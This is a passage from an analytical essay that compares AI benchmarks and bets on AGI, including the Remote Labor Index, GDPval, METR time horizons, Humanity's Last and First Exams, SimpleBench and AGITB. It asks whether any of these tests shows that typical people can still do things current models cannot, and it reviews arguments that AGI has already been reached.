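| | Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries |
| | Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

An adult who managed all the "ordinary" tasks would score 4 out of 10, but 3 is more realistic because most people can't write an obituary that the New York Times would print.

It is hard to think of anyone who would complete 8 of the tasks. The novelist Larry McMurtry came about as close as anyone does to completing two of the hardest, with a Pulitzer Prize for *Lonesome Dove* and a shared Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*. To win this bet, he would also have needed to write a non-fiction book of the same standard and to work as both a lawyer and a programmer.

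Marcus and Brundage agreed that doing eight of the tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. They didn't claim that a generally intelligent being must be able to do them. Their bet is therefore an attempt at a sufficient condition, and the difficulty of the tasks is a problem only if people use the list as a set of requirements. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and it is right that failing them would not show that a machine falls short of ordinary people.

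The terms are generous to machines in some respects. The judges, whom Marcus and Brundage choose together, may count a task as done even if nobody has tried it, provided it is technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The terms also allow some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that people need practice to write great screenplays too, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Metaculus's weak question would be more informative with a similar rule about untried tasks.

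In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They expected AI to eventually manage most of the individual tasks they were asked about. They gave a 99% chance that an AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that one would be able to convert arbitrary proofs.

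In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but denied that its success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. In the same post, as quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

That was on September 3, 2026, and some of the tasks now look much closer than the remark implies. Within days, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), it shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An unreleased model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This result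 makes it hard to believe that the proof task is far out of reach, though it doesn't settle it, because Marcus and Brundage proposed testing a system on 20 papers from different areas and requiring all 20 to succeed. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges will have to interpret the standard to decide whether a result like this counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

The film and novel tasks are more useful for comparing models with people, because they are the only ones on the list that most adults could clearly do. A cheap test would be to show a film on its release day to 50 adults and several models, ask them all the same questions about the plot, the motives and the jokes, and have someone grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. If most of the adults passed and the models failed, the test would separate the models from typical people. The full bet can't do that, because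 nobody expects the adults to complete eight of the ten tasks.

### Freelance projects

Researchers who build a test from paid work don't have to invent suitable tasks, because customers have already decided what they want. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a floor plan, animating a product video or programming a small game. Each project includes the written brief, the files the freelancer received and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer about 11 hours and cost $200. The index excludes work that can't be done at a computer or that requires talking to the client along the way.

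An AI agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent wins the vote.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Many of its deliverables were incomplete, badly made or in files that wouldn't open. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic also reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

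Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on 59% of the projects, but this doesn't show that the index separates models from typical people, because each comparison is with the professional who did that job. This is the right standard for a client deciding whether to hire a designer or use a model. Under it, "humans" score 100% by construction, and that score combines the work of hundreds of specialists.

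One person attempting the whole index would do very badly. If animation made up 10% of the projects, a professional animator who matched the original freelancer on half of those and on one in 50 of the others would score 5% + 1.8%, or about 7%. Most adults have no such specialty and might score close to zero. Nobody has tested this, but a typical adult seems very unlikely to get anywhere near 41.3%.

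A fairer comparison would let the adult learn the software first, though that could easily take longer than the project.

### Office tasks and time horizons

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, applies the same idea to office work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and financial analysts, to write tasks based on their own work. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average. A typical task comes with reference files and asks for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other people in the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's without knowing which is which.

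At the launch, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Two equally good professionals would each win or tie somewhat more than half the time, depending on how often they tied, so 70.9% is probably above that level.

GDPval again compares models with experienced specialists in each occupation. An ordinary adult asked to produce a nurse's care plan, a lawyer's brief and an analyst's spreadsheet would lose nearly every comparison outside their own job. GDPval therefore doesn't show that ordinary people can do something models can't. Its results are also narrower than "better than a professional" suggests, because each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files. In a real office, finding out what the client wants is often a large part of the work.

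METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asks how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It works in three steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the people needed, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half of the time. This is the model's time horizon.

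If a model completed 80% of the tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 25% of those that take 30 hours, its time horizon would be eight hours. It might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, because the hours measure how long the task takes people.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On November 20, 2026, METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

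The people in the original study were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, most from leading universities and with about five years of experience. A typical adult who has never programmed would fail many of the short tasks, and extra hours wouldn't help much. A model with a 27-hour horizon would complete half of the tasks that take these professionals 27 hours, but most people would fail all of them.

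### An exam that almost nobody passes

*Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, is even further from what an ordinary person can do. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by about 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script.

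The best model in the original paper scored 8% on the full set. The score was low partly because the organizers tried each proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Models will at first score near zero on a test made this way, whatever they can do in general. A randomly chosen adult would also do badly on an exam made by giving them thousands of questions and keeping only those they got wrong.

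Scores have since risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra got 57.2% with tools, according to AGI Society, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools. The original exam contains mistakes, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%. The exam's makers have released a corrected version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October.

Phan and colleagues give no score for ordinary people, but we can estimate one. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, usually with five or more options, so someone who guessed would get at most a fifth of that quarter right, or 5% of the whole exam. A typical adult would do little better. A professor of anatomy might be able to answer the question about the hummingbird's tail, but not the ones on Palmyrene, category theory and most other subjects. Internet access would help, but much less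 than with a pub quiz, because contributors were supposed to write questions that a quick search can't answer.

When the model scored 8% in early 2025, it was already ahead of nearly everyone, so the score was not evidence that models lacked something ordinary people have. The 74.2% isn't proof of general intelligence either, since a system that knows more facts than any professor could still be unable to learn a simple new routine. The exam is useful for comparing models with one another and with the frontier of academic knowledge.

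### Learning a job instead of already knowing it

All these tests measure what a candidate can already do. One can fairly object that they should instead measure what a candidate can learn. Nilsson wanted machines that could be taught a job, and most people can learn to do at least one job well over several months. An adult who scores zero on the *Remote Labor Index* may still become a good dental receptionist in that time.

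This reply is serious because people's usefulness at work depends a great deal on what they learn there. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its software as the staff who maintained it. The contractors were skilled programmers, so most of the difference presumably came from the staff's knowledge of that code. A test that gives every candidate a new task with complete instructions doesn't measure what people learn on the job. In GDPval and the *Remote Labor Index*, nothing a model does on one project can help it with the next.

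Learning one job isn't enough to show generality, though, because a program that learned only to handle insurance claims would pass. The same person could have become a receptionist, a bus driver or a claims handler. A reasonable test would therefore use a job chosen at random from those most adults can learn, with the choice kept secret until training begins.

Suppose the draw picks the front desk of a medical practice. Twenty adults without experience and several copies of a model each spend three months at similar practices. All get the same handbook, supervisor feedback and access to the appointment system, and all may keep notes. In the last two weeks, examiners count double bookings, missed messages and complaints. The pass mark is the level that practices normally expect of someone who has finished a trial period. If at least half of the adults reached it and the models didn't, the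 test would separate the models from typical people in a way that none of the tests above can.

The examiners should also record the first two weeks. A current model would probably start ahead of the trainees, since its training covers medical terms, polite phrases and how appointment systems work. Both would have to learn on the job that Dr. Patel always runs late on Tuesdays, or that one patient's daughter must hear about every change. If the model began at 80% of the required standard and stayed there, while the trainees rose from 40% to 95%, its early lead would have hidden a weakness in learning.

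Nobody seems to have published a test in which current models and ordinary adults train for the same job for months under the same conditions. AGI Society includes Nilsson's employment test in its survey of proposals and acknowledges that some of the proposed abilities remain unexamined in Astra. Companies that use AI agents for long periods must have relevant records, but those records rarely include a group of human trainees who started on the same day. The cost isn't prohibitive, since paying twenty trainees $3,000 a month for three months would come to $180,000, less than a fifth of the computing budget that Marcus and Brundage would allow for a single task.

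## What can most people still do that current models cannot?

Learning a job over months is one of many tasks that critics say humans can do and AI can't. In July 2025 Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American that AGI will have arrived when people "can no longer come up with problems" that humans can do and AI cannot. He called this an observational definition and offered it alongside the foundation's usual one, which is matching human learning efficiency.

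### The "no problems left" definition

This definition is practical because it needs no theory of intelligence. A critic who thinks AI lacks something can name a task that anyone can then try on people and on a model. The foundation's example that summer was its first set of video games. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," it wrote, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. Kamradt said at the time that no AI had beaten a single level in internal tests. The leading models have since overtaken the average tester, so anyone who uses this definition to argue that AGI has not arrived needs another task.

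Which tasks count depends on which people are compared with the models. If one person's success is enough, an AI would have to match the best glassblower, diagnostician and mimic at their own specialties. Kamradt seems to have had ordinary people in mind, since he said that the average human can do the foundation's puzzles. It makes more sense to count only tasks that at least half of adults can do and that involve intelligence, which excludes bodily functions such as digestion.

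Even with those limits, the definition is very strict, because a long enough search will find a failure in almost anyone. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 99% of adults can do each one, and failures are independent. Only 37% of adults could do all 100. Each of the others fails at something that nearly everyone else can do, such as recognizing faces or telling left from right, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. A single odd failure should therefore count for little. A whole type of task that most people can do and every current model fails would be much better evidence.

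### Trick questions

Trick questions used to be a good candidate for something most people can do and models cannot. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. In an invented question of the same kind, a woman puts a lit candle on the roof of her car, drives along a motorway for half an hour and parks. If the candle burns down a centimetre every ten minutes, how much shorter is the candle on the roof now? A careless reader answers three centimetres, but the candle would have fallen off during the drive.

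People averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in an early version of the results, and by November 2025 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 76.4%, according to SimpleBench. A year later the makers had crossed out their statement on the test's website that people outperform every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%.

The human average is imprecise because, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains, it comes from giving some of the questions to nine people. If their scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 76% to 91%. The test no longer separates the best models from typical people, and given this uncertainty, it may have stopped doing so as early as 2025.

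### Getting easy questions right every time

A model can have a high average score and still sometimes fail at something very easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a test of 544 easy questions that Google DeepMind released on November 24. In one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

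The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of an original question and three close variations. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives these results:

| Test-taker | Correct on a single attempt | Groups with all 16 answers correct |
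|---|---|---|
| People | 90.8% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.7% |
| Lowest of the 18 models | – | 18.6% |

On a single attempt, Astra does better than people, completing 92.4% of the groups. The human score for whole groups is missing, but it can't average more than 90.8%, because people answer 90.8% of single questions correctly and completing a group requires getting all 16 answers right.

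The true human figure is probably well below that limit. If a person's mistakes were independent, the chance of 16 correct answers would be 0.908^16, or about 21%. A person asked the same question four times would remember her answer, but even one attempt at each of the four variations would give a chance of 0.908^4, or about 68%.

The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. According to Faisal, at least three of four people also had to get it right. The best model still scores higher, so there is no sign that the exam separates it from typical people, though it may well separate some weaker models from them.

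About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Until December 15, Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which is roughly the search that Kamradt's definition requires.

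### Judging a scene at a glance

People can tell what kind of scene they are looking at within about 150 milliseconds, and quickly sense what is about to fall or what somebody wants. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests this kind of judgment. In an invented example, a picture shows a man halfway up a ladder that stands on a wet plastic sheet, and a woman running towards him with her arms out. Most people would see at once that the ladder is slipping and that she wants to steady it. Test-takers answer in their own words, and the scoring compares each answer with specific points that people have annotated.

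In October 2026 people had a pass rate of 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, reached 53.6% at maximum reasoning effort. This is the best current evidence of a separation. If 93.1% is the average of individual scores, at most about 15% of the participants can have done as badly as Astra. Participants missed 6.9% on average, and anyone who did as badly as Astra missed at least 46.4%, so a larger share would have pulled the average below 93.1% even if everyone else had a perfect score. The result therefore comes close to meeting even the stricter standard of a test that 90% of adults pass.

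One reason for caution is that people helped define the correct answers, which favors human test-takers when a picture is open to interpretation. Another is that the comparison used a model older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Typical people also lost their lead on the ARC-AGI-3 games in less than half a year, so this lead may not last long either.

It isn't clear whether the models fail to see the important details or fail to draw the right conclusion from them. One way to find out would be to replace each picture with a written description. If the models then did as well as people, the weakness would lie mainly in their vision. But a description such as "the ladder is on a wet plastic sheet" already picks out the detail that matters. A better description would list everything in the picture, including irrelevant details such as the colour of the man's socks.

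### Fast games and films

Fast video games require quick perception as well as good judgment. Models from 2025 were far behind the median player in the AI GameStore test, but they are too old for that result to be much evidence about models in December 2026. The ARC-AGI-3 games don't provide that evidence either, because they wait for the player to move and so don't test speed.

A good test would use new games. Kamradt told Scientific American that popular games have a lot of public training data, and that developers who know a game may unintentionally build their own insights into the program that plays it. The test should also run each game at several speeds. If a model loses only because each move takes five seconds, faster chips could raise its score without changing the model. If it still loses to most people at a tenth of the normal speed, slow responses can't be the main reason.

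Nobody seems to have published late-2026 scores for models and ordinary adults who watched the same new film. It is still unclear whether most people do better than current models at understanding films or playing fast games.

### Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should be able to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and some water, and work out how to use the coffee machine. Most adults could probably do this in most homes, although many would fail with an elaborate espresso machine. No one seems to have measured the human pass rate.

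A language model on a server fails this test because it has no hands. A person paralysed from the neck down would fail too, but could tell a helper exactly what to do. The test could therefore be changed so that it doesn't require a body. A helper would wear a camera and follow spoken instructions literally, while a model or an adult in another building guided her through making a cup of coffee. If most adults succeeded and the models didn't, the models would be failing at perception or planning. The leading models would probably do well, since the task mostly requires everyday knowledge and reading labels, but they could misjudge a direction and send the helper to the wrong cupboard.

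A robot run by a general model has a harder job, because it also has to grip the mug, pour without spilling and notice when the filter is crooked. Success at rehearsed tasks in a laboratory or factory wouldn't show that it could pass, because the test requires an unfamiliar kitchen. A convincing trial would send robots and ordinary adults to the same 20 unfamiliar homes and compare how often each made a cup of coffee. No one seems to have published such a trial, so there are no pass rates to compare, though people may well still be far ahead.

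### Learning over weeks and months

People who start a new job gradually learn names, routines and whom to ask about what. Kamradt told Scientific American that most AI tests consist of separate questions, while everyday decisions usually depend on what happened earlier. ARC-AGI-3 improved on this by using games, but its human players had only about 20 minutes for each one.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in 2025, but the test barred external tools. Current agents can keep records in files, as Frieder's agents do. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the paper prize in the 2026 ARC Prize contest, gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

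If an office assistant reads and hears 10,000 words a day, that is 600,000 words over 60 working days. In 2025, some models could already take in about that much at once, so the amount of text is not an obvious obstacle, though models may not be able to use all of it well.

Notes work well for facts, such as which supplier delivers on Fridays, but are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling from a regular customer's tone that she is about to complain. People learn these skills with practice. A model could perhaps learn them through further training. Frieder's system records its agents' work in a form that suits such training, although nobody trained it on the test games. It is less clear whether a few weeks of experience in one office would teach a model much this way.

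Learning to read difficult handwriting would make a good test. Each candidate could spend six weeks reading one person's terrible handwriting in letters and getting corrections, then read new letters by the same person. A model that could keep the old letters as examples might do well without any change to its parameters. If it didn't improve while most adults did, this would be strong evidence of a gap in learning. Neither models nor people have a score on anything similar yet, so we don't know whether there is a gap. But one is quite plausible, because Frieder's agents had nine hours for the whole contest and people keep learning in a job for years.

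### Long everyday tasks

Someone who moves house has to cancel contracts, pack, book a van, redirect the post and notice when the van hasn't come. Critics often argue that models can't do long tasks like this because small errors add up. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong and any error ruins the result, a task with 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

That reasoning leaves out the fact that people notice and correct most of their mistakes, which is how they get through a day. They got 9.2% of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, and at that rate they would finish 100 steps without a mistake about once in 15,000 tries. Astra got 2.2% wrong. If it caught and corrected 90% of its mistakes, it would finish the 100 steps correctly about 80% of the time, while a person with the human error rate would need to catch nearly 98% to do as well. These error rates come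 from puzzle-like questions and surely don't carry over to packing boxes, but the example shows that we can't infer much about long tasks from accuracy on single questions unless we also know how often the test-taker catches mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues think reliability matters as much for agents, but they tested only single questions so that the results would depend on the model and not on its harness. Some evidence suggests that models can keep working toward a goal for a long time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, a role-playing game that takes most people many hours, although the game is old and there are many guides to it online. METR's time horizons cover even longer tasks, but most of those involve software, and a typical adult would fail them.

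A better test would give 50 adults and several models the same household errand, such as moving an elderly relative's phone, electricity and bank accounts to a new address. Everyone would get two weeks, a phone line and an email account, and the people they contacted would sometimes make mistakes. Some adults would forget a form or give up while on hold, so the human pass rate could be lower than expected. Until someone runs such a test, this gap is also unproven.

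### Does AGITB separate people from machines?

*AGITB* (Šprogar, 2025) describes a set of tests that, according to its abstract, humans pass and no current AI does. If this were right, the tests would provide exactly the separation that Kamradt's definition requires.

The tests work with streams of ones and zeros. At each step, the system under test receives a short row of bits, such as ten, and has to predict the next row. It must meet 13 requirements, 12 of which a program can check automatically. Here are some of them:

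- **Genesis.** Before the system has received any input, it must predict an empty row.
- **Sensitivity.** Two systems that differ must remain different, even after a long run of identical input.
- **Refractory period.** The system must be unable to learn a sequence in which the same bit is on twice in a row, because a neuron needs a rest after firing.
- **Adaptability.** The system must learn repeating patterns of different lengths.
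- **Stagnation.** The system must eventually reach a limit beyond which it can't learn any more.
- **Generalization.** After a disruption, a system that has learned a pattern must predict better than one that hasn't.

Šprogar didn't test any people. Šprogar writes that the tests can't be directly verified in humans, because nobody can compare the internal states of two brains, but that "we can assume that humans inherently satisfy most requirements". Šprogar concedes that an adult might appear to fail the genesis requirement, because the adult's brain already has experience and might predict something, and gives a fetus receiving its first input as an example of a human who would pass.

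People would also seem to fail the refractory requirement if an examiner tested them by their behaviour. Someone who has seen a lamp stay on for the last five steps will predict that it will be on at the next. The requirement describes how a single neuron fires rather than what a person can learn. It is also unclear why a generally intelligent being must eventually run out of room to learn. A person with unlimited memory would fail the stagnation requirement, but nobody would think her less intelligent.

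Šprogar argues, from reasoning rather than test results, that language models fail the genesis requirement because developers have already trained them, and that further testing is therefore pointless. But the same reasoning rules out every adult. Šprogar also claims that language models can't acquire new knowledge purely from prompts, which is hard to reconcile with agents that now learn the rules of unfamiliar games as they play.

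Two of the requirements, adaptability and generalization, bear on intelligence, and an examiner could test people on them using a row of ten lamps. Under AGITB's rules, a pattern that repeats every five steps could take about 26 billion forms, so nobody could memorize them all. But a person with pencil and paper could pass by writing down the rows and copying the one from five steps back. A current model could do this too. AGITB therefore doesn't show a separation between models and typical people.

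### A missing ability, a missing body or a setting?

Of the gaps that remain, only the one in judging scenes rests on scores for both people and a recent model. The others are plausible but unmeasured. For all of them it matters what causes the failure, because some people would fail the same tests for reasons that have little to do with intelligence:

| Task | What might close the gap | Who else might fail |
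|---|---|---|
| Judging a scene from a picture | Better vision, or better judgment about what the model sees | Blind people |
| Playing fast, unfamiliar games | Faster hardware or quicker perception | Blind people and many paralysed people |
| Making coffee in a strange kitchen | A robot body and the skill to control it | Many paralysed people |
| Learning a job over months | Notes and searchable records, or a better way to learn from experience | People with severe amnesia |
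| Completing long everyday tasks | Better checking, and a record of what is already done | People with severe amnesia |

Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, earned a university degree and wrote books. She would have scored zero on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, so passing it in its present form should not count as necessary for general intelligence. Her case does not show that the judgment behind the test is unnecessary, because she would have understood the danger if someone had described the slipping ladder to her.

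People with disabilities rely on descriptions, helpers and notebooks, and an examiner can give a model equivalent aids. If the model then does as well as most people, it had lacked a sense, a body or a memory. If it still fails, it probably lacks an ability. Without this step, an examiner can easily mistake the effect of a setting for a missing ability. For example, according to OpenAI, no leading model on the leaderboard had solved any level of the game cd82 beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarize a long history.

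A notebook would help the accountant with amnesia keep appointments, but she might still never become good at a new trade. If a model with excellent notes had the same limitation, it would have a weakness in learning that most adults don't have. This wouldn't show that it lacks general intelligence, just as it doesn't in her case.

### Would typical people pass ARC-AGI-4?

The ARC Prize Foundation plans its next test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, though the foundation had released no official material when they wrote.

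The foundation believes AI systems showed in 2026 that they can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples are OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. On this view, people may still have an advantage in thinking of the idea or the problem.

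Hardly anyone has ideas that good, however. Most adults have never patented anything, let alone posed a mathematical problem worth solving. If ARC-AGI-4 requires ideas that are new to the world, typical people will fail it, so a model's failure won't show that it is less capable than they are.

People often invent small things. They fold a napkin to steady a wobbly table, or change the rules of a game so a younger child can join in. A test of this sort of invention would only need problems that are new to the person taking it, and most people might well pass.

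Tests of invention are hard to score. Suppose that in an automatic test the player has to build something from simulated parts that carries water across a gap. A program can check whether the water arrives, but a model can then try thousands of designs and keep the best, which turns the task into a search, and models are already very good at searching. If human judges decide instead whether an idea is original, the result will depend on their taste, and two panels might disagree about who passed. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as it does in ARC-AGI-3, where extra moves lower the score.

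To show whether ARC-AGI-4 separates models from typical people, the foundation will need to report the median score of individual testers, preferably on the same hidden tasks the models have to solve. Another panel score of 100% wouldn't show that most people can pass.

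## Do the test results show that general intelligence has been reached?

If most people fail a test, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model is less intelligent than they are. Some people make the much stronger claim that, once we exclude every test ordinary people would fail, no remaining test could count against the leading models.

### The argument from exclusion

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

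1. Typical people have general intelligence.
2. A fair test of general intelligence must therefore pass typical people.
3. Current models pass every test that typical people pass.
4. So current models pass every fair test, and no fair test denies them general intelligence.

The conclusion is true if the premises are, but it doesn't imply that the models have general intelligence. To show that, we would also have to assume that anything that passes every fair test is generally intelligent. Ned Block designed his giant look-up table as a counterexample to assumptions of this kind.

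People who reject the argument disagree about where it goes wrong:

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Typical people have general intelligence | Those who think "general intelligence" doesn't name a single thing |
| A fair test must pass typical people | Those who define AGI by expert skill or economic value |
| Models pass every test that typical people pass | Those who think people can still do things that models can't, including the ARC Prize Foundation |
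| Whatever passes every fair test is generally intelligent | Those who think it also matters how a system produces its answers |

A commentary in Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) defends the second claim, arguing that the bar shouldn't be so high that most humans would fail. OpenAI's definition sets it that high because it compares a machine with the whole workforce rather than with one person.

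### An early case for AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig, argued that language models had already crossed the important threshold. It compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was far slower and less reliable than today's computers but is now recognized as the first general-purpose computer. A language model can attempt a task that someone has just made up, while a narrow system does only the tasks its engineers trained it for. One such made-up task is finding "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, like "give" and "take".

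Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed only that the models of 2023 were competent at almost any information task that people can do, provided that the task can be posed and answered in ordinary language and that performance can be measured. Their case doesn't depend on models matching people at everything, which they clearly didn't in 2023. The conditions exclude much of what is still in dispute, such as judging a scene from a picture. One can accept that these models were general in this sense and still think they fell far short of a typical person.

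They also suggest four reasons why commentators resist the conclusion: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. They consider the first healthy. The other three are guesses about the critics' motives, and the critics could be right even if those guesses are correct.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's distinction between two kinds of criticism is more useful. An empirical criticism predicts that a certain way of building AI won't work, so a good enough test result refutes it. A prescriptive criticism holds that a machine must both pass the test and be built in the right way. They reject prescriptive criticisms because they think that if passing a test isn't enough, someone should improve the test.

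### Chen and colleagues in Nature

The best-known recent case is by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which Nature published in February. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at UC San Diego. (Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.)

Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They don't think there is a sharp threshold, so they reason from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They require breadth across many subjects and real depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the article for the University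 of California, that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

The evidence comes in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Do typical people reach it? | Had models reached it by February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields | No | Yes |
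| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No | No |

The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis later in 2026 make the top tier look much closer. Chen and colleagues argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The problem, as with IQ tests, is that one skill predicts others less well in a model than in a person. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes this pattern as a jagged landscape. A mathematician can almost certainly follow the plot of a film, but a model could reach the expert tier and still be unable to do something that nearly everyone can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig similarly argue that professional exams can be less informative about a model than about a person, because developers may have tuned the model to them.

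This objection has weakened since February, because researchers have tested some of the easy things directly. GPT-6.2 Astra makes fewer mistakes than people do on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Their replies to objections

Chen and colleagues answer about ten objections. These are some of the main ones, as reported by Johnson and in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

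| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, imagined as always giving accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked |
| They have no model of the world | Having one only requires being able to say what would happen if things were different |
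| They make things up | People have false memories and often state them confidently |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year |

The chess example contradicts Chollet's definition, in which the speed of learning is what matters. The two masters are equally good at chess, but most of us would guess that the one who needed a single year would learn a new game faster. The example therefore shows that slow learners can be highly skilled, which Chollet never denied.

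A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* adds that models have far more memory, data and energy than any person. On this view, calling their results human-level intelligence is like firing a cannonball, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The analogy is fair as a point about efficiency, but it misses that a model can do many different things with its resources, while a cannonball can't even choose where to land.

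The reply about goals is too brief, as the commenter Will Conner complains in Daily Nous. Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly, and the Oracle example merely assumes that it doesn't. Conner also notes that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. But an employee who works only on what her boss assigns is no less intelligent, as long as she can work out the intermediate steps. An examiner can test whether a model works out such steps by giving it a vague assignment and watching what it does first.

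Another commenter, Daniel Story, objects that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for motor control as a bias towards humans. This is a fair criticism of the word "bias", but it hardly affects their conclusion, because their definition requires only "almost all" cognitive tasks, and a paralysed person would also fail the ones that need motor control.

Critics also say that models merely interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between examples they have already seen. Another commenter on Leiter Reports replies that interpolation is hard to define when the data have many dimensions. Suppose a new case has 1,000 independent features, each with a 1% chance of lying outside the range of the training examples. The chance that all 1,000 lie inside is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. By this standard, nearly every new case requires going beyond the data,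 so critics need a better account of what models supposedly can't do.

### The "AGI era"

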